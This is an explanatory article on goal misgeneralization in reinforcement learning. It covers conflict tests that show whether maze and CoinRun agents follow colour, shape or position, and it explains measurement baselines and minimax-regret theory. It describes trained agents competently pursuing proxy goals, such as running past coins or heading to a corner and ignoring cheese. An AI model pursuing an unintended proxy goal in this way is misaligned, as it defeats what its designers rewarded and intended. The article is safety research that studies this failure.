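# Which cues reinforcement learning agents use to find goals: colour, shape and position in controlled mazes

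## How a conflict test shows which cue an agent follows

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called an agent, to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated maze. The agent receives a number, the reward, when it does what its designers want, and over many attempts it learns to act in ways that earn more reward. An agent rewarded for reaching an object can learn to find it by its colour, its shape or the place where it usually lies. Each of these properties is a cue. When all the cues lead to the same object, the agent scores the same whichever one it uses. To find out which one it learned, researchers have to build scenes, called conflict tests, in which the cues lead to different objects or places. Several groups have run such tests since 2021, mostly in small computer-generated mazes.

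### What the agent learns from

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In a maze, the policy takes in a picture of the scene and gives a probability to each move: up, down, left or right. An episode is one attempt, from the starting square until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time. Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually discounted so that later rewards are worth less. Discounting gives shorter routes to the goal a higher return. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17.

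The maze agents learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO trains an actor, which outputs the action probabilities, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. After each batch of play, PPO follows the policy gradient, the direction of change in the network's settings that raises expected reward. This makes actions more probable if they turned out better than the critic's estimate and less probable if they turned out worse. PPO also clips the update, which removes any gain from changing a probability by more than about a fifth at once.

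The actor and critic often share a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across an image and passes on how strongly each patch matches them. The image reaches the network as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, called colour channels, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is 255 in the red and green channels and 0 in the blue, so no single channel represents yellow. The network receives only these separate channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) point out in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that people have no conscious access to them. The network that Brown and Young (2026) used in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* starts with 32 filters, each covering 8 by 8 pixels in all three channels. Two more layers of filters follow, and then 512 numbers, from which the actor computes a score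 for each of four moves and the critic computes a single value. The network has 4.8 million adjustable parameters, which all start out random.

An agent that trains in one fixed maze can memorise a route. Researchers prevent this with procedural generation, in which a program builds a new level for each episode, with its own walls, starting square and object positions. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built sixteen game-like environments this way, and several of the experiments on cues adapt them. In one trial, agents that were given the same sequence of levels every time became competent at the early levels but did badly when the order was random, having learned almost nothing about the game in general. With varied levels, agents needed as many as 10,000 before they did as well on new levels as on old ones. A conflict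 test depends on this variety, because an agent that has memorised routes will fail in any new scene, and researchers cannot tell from its failure which cue it was using.

### Why the reward does not choose between cues

If the walls vary between training levels but the goal is always a yellow line in the top right corner, the rules "go to what is yellow", "go to the line" and "go to the top right" all lead the agent along the same path to the same reward. PPO adjusts the network using only the agent's actions and the rewards that followed, so it cannot distinguish between these rules. Other rules fit equally well, such as "go to something that is both yellow and a line" or "go to anything that is neither wall nor floor".

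*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity. Two goals are ambiguous over a set of training situations if the same policies are best for both in every one. If the two goals diverge sharply in some new situation, a training procedure that guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves as well as possible in training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call the unintended goal a proxy goal. It leads to similar behaviour to the true goal in most training situations but radically different behaviour in some new ones. Training gives no signal against a proxy goal in levels where pursuing it is also the best way to pursue the true goal. This shows that training can produce the wrong agent, but not how likely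 it is to do so.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe two sets of weights for the same network that both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which set training produces depends partly on inductive biases, meaning the tendencies of the network and the training method to favour some solutions over others, and partly on chance. The chance comes from the seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the levels it is trained on.

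Researchers have expectations about which cues agents will favour, but no established laws. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) expect agents to pick up proxies that rest on simpler features than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, offers a possible reason why simplicity matters. In a network with only three parameters, a simpler goal that fixes one parameter leaves a surface of settings that work, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, and a search is more likely to find the surface. The post's two writers offer this as a guess and ran no experiments, and a commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

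Even if the guess is right, we still don't know which cue is the simple one. Colour might seem simpler because it is in the input as raw numbers, whereas the network has to work out shape from many pixels together. Ramanauskas and Şimşek mention this argument and treat it as something to test by experiment.

### A red line and a yellow gem

In the best-known conflict test with two visual cues, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. This made position useless as a cue and left colour and shape. They then put the agent into new mazes where the yellow line was replaced by two objects, a red line with the old goal's shape and a yellow gem with its colour.

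The agent has never had to choose between such objects. As Brown and Young note of their own maze agents, the training objective does not constrain what an agent does with a new pair, and there is no reason in advance to expect orderly behaviour. Four kinds of result are possible.

- The agent goes to the gem in most levels. It follows colour, or at least some property that the gem's colour shares with the old goal's. "Yellow" is a person's description, and the network may be using only part of it, such as brightness in the green channel.
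- It goes to the red line. Shape, or something in the picture that depends on shape, outweighs the change of colour.
- It goes briskly to one or the other about equally often. This is the hardest result to read. The agent may weigh the two cues about evenly, or head for whichever object is nearer, or respond to something that both objects have. Red and yellow, for example, look identical in the red channel.
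- It wanders, and touches an object late or not at all. Either its navigation has broken down in the new scene, or it can still navigate but recognises neither object as a goal. An agent that had learned "both yellow and a line" could end up here.

In the original experiment the agent mostly chose the gem, though later work changed what that result seems to mean.

### Two measurements and a baseline

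A count of choices is not enough to tell these results apart. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, who repeated the test in smaller mazes, recorded two quantities for every agent. Preference is the share of test levels in which the agent reaches a given object before the other. The term does not imply desire. Capability is how well the agent navigates, whatever its target, which they measured by average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach a goal, compared with about 96 for an agent moving at random.

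The test needs both a preference score and episode length. A random walker should reach the line first in roughly half the levels and the gem first in the other half, so it would get the same preference score as a skilled agent that is indifferent between them. Episode length distinguishes the two, because a random walker usually takes longer. Length alone doesn't show which object the agent reached, because reaching either one ends the episode.

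Average episode length can mislead. Ramanauskas and Şimşek describe an agent that is fully capable in more than half the levels and gets stuck in the rest. With a limit of 500 steps, getting stuck in two levels out of five raises the average to about 200, although the median stays at 4. They report that this rarely happened. A long episode is also ambiguous, as with the wandering agent, because the agent may have lost its skill or have nothing to aim for. One way to check is to run the same agent in new mazes with the original yellow line. If it still arrives in about 4 steps, it can navigate, and the problem is in what it recognises.

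For each pair of objects, Brown and Young run 100 episodes and record how often the agent reaches object A first, object B first, or neither within 200 steps. Counting the failures prevents a few lucky contacts from looking like a strong preference, though the "neither" count again combines agents that cannot find their way with agents that do not seek either object.

Cramped mazes are another source of error, since an agent on its way to the gem may step on the line simply because it lies in the agent's path. Langosco and colleagues excluded cases where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redesigned the mazes to have no dead ends, so there was always a way round, and then measured how much accidental contact remained. They placed a yellow line and an invisible object in the maze and let an agent walk to the line. The agent stepped on the invisible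 object first in about 20% of levels.

That figure is a contact baseline, the rate at which an agent touches an object it is ignoring. Because of these accidental contacts, even an agent that pursued only yellow would reach the gem first in about 80% of levels. A score of 80% therefore indicates a full preference for yellow, and 65% lies halfway between indifference and full preference. The baseline applies only to these 5-by-5 mazes, and a different layout would need its own. In a platform game where the goal was a coin, Langosco and colleagues likewise made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent would run into it by chance.

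### When a preference counts as goal misgeneralization

Researchers run these tests largely because of goal misgeneralization, a failure in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded or intended. Langosco and colleagues define it as a case where the agent earns low reward in the new environment but still acts in a goal-directed way.

To make "goal-directed" precise they compare two explanations of the path the agent takes, written τ. On one explanation the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, and the probability of the path is an average over many candidate reward functions. On the other it comes from a "device", a policy that optimises nothing, with an average over many such policies. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if, on average over the agent's paths,

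p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ).

The calculation was tested in a small grid where any open square could be the goal. One policy kept walking to the goal's old square after the goal had moved, and the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that its path came from an agent. Another policy had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting square changed, and its probability was 0.07. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't specify how low "low reward" has to be. In practice, the maze experiments rely on preference and episode length.

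Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the network contains a representation of the goal or a "desire" for it. They also require the system to have the capabilities needed for the intended goal. An agent that walks straight to the gem in four steps meets this condition, since walking to the line takes the same skill.

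If the agent lacks that skill, the failure is one of capability. Shah and colleagues give a clear example from a three-dimensional navigation task. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and pursued no particular goal. The type of failure affects which remedy is likely to help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with one internal model of how the world works and another of what is rewarded. Improving its model of the world should reduce blunders, but if its model of reward is biased, the same improvement can make matters worse because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

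A badly written reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. Suppose designers want an agent to touch lines but mistakenly reward it for touching anything yellow. An agent that collects yellow gems scores highly, and the fault lies in the reward. Suppose instead that they reward touching lines, but all the lines in training happen to be yellow. An agent that goes for yellow gems in the test scores badly on the reward that trained it, which Langosco and colleagues take as the mark of goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers intend, the one they write down, and the one that best describes what the system does. A bad reward is a mismatch between the first two, and goal misgeneralization is a mismatch between the last two. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can occur together.

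Whether the agent has failed depends on what its designer intended. Training on yellow lines does not determine whether the agent should fetch a red line or a yellow gem. Langosco and colleagues call choosing the gem goal misgeneralization only if the agent is meant to collect lines. If the designer wanted yellow things, the same run, with the same preference score and episode length, would count as a success.

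## Object or place: the coin at the end of the level and the cheese in the corner

The first experiments in this line of work tested whether agents learn to seek an object or the place where it always appears. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained one agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and another to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. The reward came from touching the object, so the intended goal was less ambiguous than with the red line and the yellow gem. When the researchers moved the coin and the cheese, both agents went to where the objects had been during training.

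The team had met through AI Safety Camp, a programme that forms research groups. Langosco and colleagues published a revised version of the study in 2022, which added experiments and renamed the problem from "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralization".

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers built to test whether agents cope with levels they have not seen. In the design described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles, some of them moving, in between. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle, reaches the coin or runs out of time after 1,000 steps. Only the coin gives a reward. Since the coin is always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "run right" work equally well as strategies in every level.

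Langosco and colleagues trained their agents by PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They then tested the agents on newly generated levels with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the far wall. They saw the same behaviour with ten different seeds.

The share of coins the agent collects understates its failure. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A simple script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lies somewhere along the way. They think the trained agent's lead of 3.6 points may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and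 lava, which is plausible because an agent that dies early never reaches a coin further on. In one run the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. Another agent, which the team trained further on a reward estimated from the new levels plus one hint from a person, reached 71.70%, so a higher rate is possible in these levels.

Making the coin invisible is a more direct check. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network that has a memory. Over ten seeds, their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so they were evidently hitting it by accident. Langosco and colleagues got a less clear result from their own invisible-coin baseline. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end missed a visible coin less often than the baseline predicted. Those agents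 may have been weakly drawn to the coin, so the 2021 description of an agent that generally ignores the coin "completely" is probably a little too strong. Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline, so their percentages do not settle whether the coin attracted the agents.

### Moving a few of the coins

Koch and colleagues tested how much variety in training it takes to stop agents from heading for the end of the level instead of the coin. They trained a series of agents with the coin at a random spot in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels, and the published plot extends the range to 20%. They counted capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, in which it misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. Random coins in just 2% of levels cut goal misgeneralization to roughly a third of its rate at 0%, and larger shares reduced it further.

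Two per cent is about 2,000 levels out of 100,000. If a right-running agent hits the moved coin by accident in a little more than half of those levels, as in the tests by Armstrong and colleagues, it loses less than 1% of its total training reward. That loss was still enough for PPO to change the agent's behaviour. Later experiments tried proportions well below 2%.

The first plot also showed failures of capability becoming more common as more coins moved. Looking for coins may be harder than running right, because the agent has to visit parts of a level that it would otherwise skip. For the published version, Langosco and colleagues measured capability on levels like the training ones, where the coin is usually at the end. Their two curves therefore come from different sets of levels and cannot be added to give a total failure rate.

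In another experiment, Shah and colleagues moved the coin in every training level, but only within the rightmost 20% of the level's length and in steps of a tenth. These agents then found coins anywhere in the level. This is in one respect more striking than the 2% result, because these agents had never seen a coin in the left four-fifths of a level, while agents trained with 2% random coins had already met some levels like those in the test.

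### The cheese in the corner

Langosco and colleagues ran the maze experiment, which Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, had proposed in 2020. The environment generates each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which removes walls at random until exactly one route connects any two squares. In the original game, the cheese is at a random spot. The researchers always put it in the top right corner during training, then tested the agent on the original game, where it went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

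There is only one route to the corner, so an agent heading there reaches the cheese only if the cheese is on that route. To reach cheese on another branch, the agent has to turn off. This makes the agent's target clearer than in CoinRun, where an agent can collect many coins just by running right.

Here too, Langosco and colleagues gradually made location a less reliable guide. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and increased the region's size from 1, the corner itself, to 16. For each size, they plotted the reward on training mazes and on test mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere. The test reward rose as the region grew, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. They found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer marks the cheese exactly once the region is larger than 1.

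The training settings offer part of an explanation. The discount factor was 0.999, so arriving 20 steps late reduces an agent's reward by only about 2%. While the region is small, an agent loses little reward by heading for the corner first and picking up the cheese from there. But it still has to notice the cheese at some point, so it is odd that it ignores cheese elsewhere.

A low test reward shows that the agent missed the cheese, but not that it went to the corner instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed this in later experiments, which included a version of the corner maze. On 256 levels where the true goal and the proxy goal conflict, they also calculated the reward each agent would have received if the proxy had been the rewarded goal. The agents with low true reward scored well on this second measure, so they could still navigate and were pursuing the proxy.

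### "Get the coin", "go to the wall" or "move right"

More than one rule could lead an agent to ignore the coin. Every CoinRun level ends at a tall wall, and in training the coin lay beside it. Langosco and colleagues considered three rules that would produce different behaviour outside the training levels.

- "Get the coin" predicts that the agent goes to the coin wherever it lies.
- "Go to the wall" predicts that the agent passes a coin in mid-level and stops at the wall.
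- "Move right" predicts that the agent passes the coin and keeps going for as long as the level lets it.

The first test compared the critic's estimates of future reward across 950 images from the beginning, middle and end of levels and from beyond the end, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. If the critic had learned to associate the coin with reward, a coin in the middle of a level should have raised its estimate.

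To see what raised the estimate at the end of the level, the team calculated how strongly each pixel affected it. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin. The team was cautious about these maps because the sign of the effect was hard to interpret. For example, hazards such as buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate. The coin also showed some influence occasionally, so the maps do not rule out a minor role for it.

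To test the actor, Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. An agent seeking the wall should stop there, or turn back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and carried on to the right every time, so the true rate of doing so is very likely above 97%. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and fell as the actor moved the agent away from that position.

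The actor's and critic's outputs can conflict like this, even though both read from the same convolutional layers, because the actor uses the critic's estimates only during training. When the trained agent plays, it picks moves without them. The conflict could not appear in training because the episode ended at the coin beside the wall, so neither part ever received an image from beyond that point. The two also have different tasks. The critic has to predict when reward is near, and the wall is a good sign of that. The actor has to choose a move, and in CoinRun the best move is nearly always some form of going right.

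The permeable wall result is strong evidence against "go to the wall" as a description of what the actor does. It is weaker evidence that "moving right" is a goal for the actor rather than just a habit. Training never taught the agent to stop at a wall, so an agent with only a habit of pressing right would behave the same way.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, looked for signs of the coin in the network's internal state by letting a CoinRun agent hand over control to an expert whenever its action probabilities showed that it was uncertain. The agent rarely handed over control at a coin in the middle of a level. Most handovers came at the far right wall, where the coin had always been in training.

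They then trained two helper policies on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The first received the raw image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the numbers in the agent's second-to-last layer. It called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, apparently responding to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. The comparison shows that the coin is much harder to use in that layer than in the image, but the layer could still contain a weak signal that the helper policy failed to learn from.

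Langosco and colleagues tested their agents-and-devices measure of goal-directed behaviour in a separate 20 by 20 grid, using paths they constructed by rule to imitate the behaviours they were studying. They scored each explanation of a path by its negative log probability, so lower scores are better. For a path to the goal in its training position, the agent explanation scored 5.7 and the device explanation 20.8. For a path to the old position after the goal had moved, the scores were 14.1 and 30, which makes the agent explanation about eight million times as probable. For a path that found the goal wherever it was, they were 10.5 and 30.5. The device explanation scored better only for the policy that wandered at random when its start changed, with 69 against 72 for the agent explanation. The measure thus classified the constructed examples correctly, but the researchers did not apply it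 to the trained CoinRun or Maze networks. They acknowledge that it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities over goals and that some systems, such as groups of agents, do not fit either category. CoinRun is also hard to classify, because "always press right" is the kind of fixed rule that a device can follow.

### How a network represents a place

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested commonly used convolutional networks and found that they encode a surprising amount of information about absolute position, meaning position within the image as a whole. A convolutional filter that responds to cheese does so wherever the cheese lies in the image, so one might expect a network of such filters to recognise objects well but places poorly.

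One route is the step that follows the filters. Langosco and colleagues used the Impala network design, which *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The network takes in an image of 64 by 64 pixels and halves its width and height three times, which leaves 32 maps of 8 by 8 responses. Each map still records where in the image its filter found a match. The network then flattens the maps into a list of 2,048 numbers and feeds them to a dense layer, which has a separate weight for each pair of input and output. With 256 outputs, this layer has 524,288 weights, about 84% of the network's parameters.

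Flattening gives each place in the image its own weights, so a strong response at the top right of a map can push the agent towards one move while the same response at the bottom left has a different effect or none. If the cheese only ever appears at the top right, training never adjusts the bottom-left weights in response to cheese. The filters may therefore detect cheese at the bottom left without affecting the agent's moves.

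Trumpp and colleagues measured how much the Impala network depends on position. In a game called Bigfish they shifted the agent and the other characters across a stationary background and recorded how far the action probabilities changed. They changed substantially. The team then replaced flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each map x to its mean:

y = (1/64) Σ x(i, j), summed over all 64 positions (i, j).

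The mean is the same wherever in the map a given response occurs. With this change the action probabilities were much steadier under shifts.

Networks can also get information about position from the edges of the image. A filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the image, and many networks fill the missing part with zeros, which is called zero padding. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, found that zero padding leads networks to encode position, while networks without padding do not encode it. To see how this can work, suppose each pixel in a row of seven has the value 1 and a filter adds up each pixel and its two neighbours.

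| Stage | Values along the row |
|---|---|
| Image | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After one layer | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After two layers | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| After three layers | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The picture contains only a uniform row, but after three layers each number indicates how far its pixel is from the nearest edge. A filter with unequal weights could also distinguish left from right.

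Because of the padding, average pooling does not remove position completely. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) attributes the remaining position information to differences between channels, the separate maps that a layer produces. If one map responds mainly near the top of the image and another mainly near the bottom, their averages still indicate where an object was. Trumpp and colleagues tested their pooled network on the standard games and did not separate the goal from its usual place, so it remains open whether pooling would make an agent follow the cheese.

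### A fixed map and a moving window

The meaning of "position" also depends on the camera. In Maze, the picture shows the whole maze from above and does not scroll, so a corner of the maze stays in the same part of the image for the whole episode while the mouse moves. The network can get the positions of the corner and the mouse, and the walls between them, from a single picture.

In CoinRun the camera follows the agent, which stays in the centre of the image, so its place in the picture gives no information about how far along the level it is. It cannot count its steps either, because the network that Langosco and colleagues used has no memory and receives one frame at a time. The image does show where things are relative to the agent. Anything in the right half lies ahead, and the end wall comes into view only as the agent approaches. The agent can therefore use the wall as a landmark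 or simply keep going right.

The actor learned a different kind of position cue in each experiment. In CoinRun it learned something close to a direction, which needs no representation of absolute position, whereas in Maze it learned a location. Koch and colleagues suggested that agents learned to move as far right as possible or go to the top right, rather than to seek the coin or the cheese, because these rules are simple in terms of actions. This explanation is convincing for CoinRun but fits Maze less well, because an agent that just presses up and right soon runs into a dead end. To reach the corner, it has to find a route through a new set of walls each time, which is about as hard as finding a route to the cheese.

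The camera might also explain why varying the goal's position within a limited area worked in CoinRun but not in the maze. Coins in the last fifth of a CoinRun level were enough to make agents find coins anywhere, while cheese in a modest region of the maze was not enough. As an agent runs and jumps towards a coin near the end of a level, the coin passes through many parts of the image, and the dense layer can learn to respond to it in each. A coin in mid-level then gives the network much the same input. Cheese in the top right of a fixed map appears only in the top right of the image, so the weights for the rest of the image are not trained to respond to it. Training agents in the same corner mazes with a camera that follows the mouse could test this explanation.

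## How many training levels must separate the cues

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to cut goal misgeneralization in CoinRun to about a third. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied how small that share can be before agents go back to pursuing the proxy goal. They call the share α and define it as the proportion of training levels in which pursuing the proxy goal can reduce the agent's true reward. They proved two theorems about α, then trained agents in two kinds of maze with values of α from 0 to 1.

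### When a level separates two goals

Write θ for a level, π for a policy, R for the true goal (the one the designers reward) and R̃ for the proxy goal. V^R(π; θ) is the return that π can expect in level θ when R supplies the reward. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal:

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ).

A maze with the cheese in the corner does not separate the cues, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese.

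A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true return. In symbols, some π in argmax V^R̃(·; θ) has

V^R(π; θ) < max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − C.

Suppose the cheese lies 20 steps from the start, well away from the corner, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.999, the best possible return is 0.999^19, or about 0.98. An agent that walks to the corner and stays there gets 0, so the level is C-distinguishing for C = 0.98.

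The words "at least one" matter because another agent could visit the corner, which satisfies the proxy, and then fetch the cheese after a small delay. Training in this level gives strong evidence against staying in the corner but very little against going there first. Moving the cheese does not always make a level distinguishing, because no policy can earn any reward if walls completely enclose the cheese.

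In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of levels that are C-distinguishing rises from α in training to β in deployment. Deployment means whatever the agent faces after training, including a conflict test. The original CoinRun and Maze agents trained with α = 0.

### Why a near-perfect score can hide the wrong goal

Training is finite, so it rarely finds the best policy. Under Theorem 1, any policy whose average training return is within ε of the best therefore counts as a possible result of training, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one of these policies is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best true return there.

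Suppose α = 0.005 and ε = 0.01, and a policy always walks to the corner and stays there. The cheese is in the corner in 199 out of 200 training levels, and in those levels the policy does as well as any policy could. It can lose at most 1 in the remaining level, so its average loss is at most 0.005, half the tolerance. If every deployment level has the cheese about 20 steps away in some other place, β is 1, C is 0.98, and the policy loses almost everything.

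At α = 0 the condition holds even when ε is 0, so perfect optimisation would not help. When α is larger than ε, a policy within the tolerance can lose at most ε/α on average in the distinguishing training levels. If α is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, that limit is 0.1.

Theorem 1 shows only that the wrong policy is possible. A policy that fetches the cheese wherever it is also falls within the tolerance, and the proof gives no reason to expect one over the other. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately left inductive bias out of the theorem, so it doesn't cover networks, images or which cues are easy to learn. Nobody can know ε for a training run in advance, so the value of α at which agents start to behave correctly has to be found by experiment.

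### Two mazes without colour or shape

Both mazes have 13 by 13 squares, and each square becomes a wall with a probability of 25%. The agent is a mouse that can take at most 128 steps per episode. It receives the maze and a border around it as a 15 by 15 grid with several channels of zeros and ones. One channel marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, which appears as a single 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network each level only as grids of zeros and ones, in which the cheese has a position but no colour or shape. The network therefore never has to work out what an object is. The experiments test object against place and object against object, but they cannot test colour against shape. The code library *jaxgmg*, which includes both mazes, can also draw the levels as colour images, but the experiments did not use these.

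*Cheese in the Corner* repeats the earlier object-or-place test, with the top left corner as the proxy. Reaching the corner doesn't end the episode, so the mouse can still go to the cheese afterwards. *Cheese on a Dish* adds a dish as a distractor. In non-distinguishing levels, the cheese lies on the dish at a random spot. In distinguishing levels, the generator places the two independently, and touching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that reaches the dish first can't get the cheese.

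The team adapted this second maze from the test with the red line and the yellow gem. The maze had no colours to make the unintended cue attractive, so they encoded the dish in six identical channels and the cheese in one.

### Ten per cent in one maze, one per cent in the other

Ordinary training in these experiments is *domain randomization*, which generates a fresh batch of levels for every round of PPO, always with the same α. Each agent trained for 200 million steps with α set to 0, 1 or one of several values between 0.00001 and 0.1. The team used eight seeds in the corner maze and three in the dish maze, and tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Walls enclose the cheese in a few of these levels, so the scores of agents trained at α = 1 are a better estimate of the highest achievable score than 1 is.

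In the corner maze, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish maze, they pursued the cheese once about 1% were. Poor navigation did not cause the low scores, since the agents still reached the proxy and did well in non-distinguishing levels at every α.

At α = 1%, an agent learned to go to the corner even though it played at least 15,000 episodes in levels from the distinguishing generator. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, so 200 million steps contain at least 1.5 million episodes, and 1% of those is 15,000.

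Two differences between the mazes might explain the gap, though no experiment isolates either one. First, going to the dish forfeits the cheese, whereas going to the corner may only delay reaching it, so the dish maze penalises the proxy more consistently. Second, ordinary levels of the dish maze place cheese all over the grid, so the network can learn to respond to it everywhere before having to choose between cheese and dish. Ordinary levels of the corner maze place cheese only in the corner, so the network has to learn from the few distinguishing levels both to respond to cheese in every other square and to prefer it to the corner.

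In the dish maze at α = 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past 200 million steps, which fits the idea that longer training shrinks ε. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps were not enough to stop them.

### Six copies of the dish

According to Appendix F.2 of the paper, the researchers duplicated the channels to encourage the agent to rely on the dish, which makes for a clearer case of goal misgeneralization. The 1% figure therefore comes from a maze designed to favour the wrong cue.

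At α = 0 with one channel each, the cheese and dish channels are identical in every training image, so the reward gives no reason to follow one over the other. Copying the dish channel increases its salience, meaning how strongly a feature drives learning compared with other features that predict reward equally well. It adds no information, since all the copies mark the same square. The salience probably increases because each copy has its own weights in the network's first layer. When the mouse reaches the cheese on the dish, training adjusts the weights for all six copies at once, and their combined effect grows faster than that of the single cheese channel.

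In Appendix N, Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of dish channels (1, 3, 6, 12 and 24) at four values of α between 0.03% and 1%. With a single channel, every training method was fairly resistant to goal misgeneralization, even at the small values of α. Adding channels made ordinary training much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish. Each setting had only three seeds, but the mazes, the rewards and the best possible behaviour stayed the same throughout, so changing how the dish was represented in the input was enough to change which object the agent learned to seek.

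This also means that changing the encoding can raise or lower the share of training levels needed to tell two objects apart, so 1% is not a fixed requirement.

### Why 2% went so far in CoinRun

The CoinRun and corner experiments used the same training algorithm, basic network design, discount factor and number of training steps. Yet separating the cues in 2% of training levels made a large difference in CoinRun, while the corner maze needed about 10%. Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured success. At 2%, Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents still ran past some coins, though less often, whereas 10% is roughly where the failure disappears in the corner maze.

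The published settings differ in several other ways.

| | CoinRun | Cheese in the Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Colour image that follows the agent | Grid of zeros and ones showing the whole maze |
| Training levels | 100,000, used repeatedly | New levels in each batch |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| PPO clip range | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Passes over each batch | 3 | 5 |

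The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, was ten times higher in CoinRun, so the CoinRun agents may have learned more from the same number of rare levels. The entropy bonus was also ten times higher, although this comparison is rough because the reward scales differ. The bonus rewards an agent for keeping its action probabilities spread out, which leads to more wandering and more chance encounters with a moved object.

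Repeated levels could also help, because the CoinRun agents encountered the same moved coins repeatedly. Their accidental contacts with those coins could help too, because they gave PPO many examples of a mid-level coin followed by a reward.

Those accidents make the result harder to explain by the size of the penalty alone. At α = 2%, they keep the loss from ignoring moved coins below 1% of the training reward, whereas a maze agent that stays in the corner can lose up to 2%. If the size of the loss decided the outcome, the maze agents should have changed first.

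No one has tested these differences between the two environments one at a time, so the cause of the gap is unknown. The dish experiment comes closest to a controlled test, but it covers only how an object is encoded.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If distinguishing levels are rare, a trainer can look for them and use them more often. It need not know what the proxy goal is, because an agent that pursues a proxy performs unusually badly in exactly those levels. *Regret* measures how badly:

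G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ).

Regret is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets. A mouse that sits in the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there and 0.98 when the cheese is 20 steps away. When walls enclose the cheese, the mouse's regret is also 0, because no policy could have done better.

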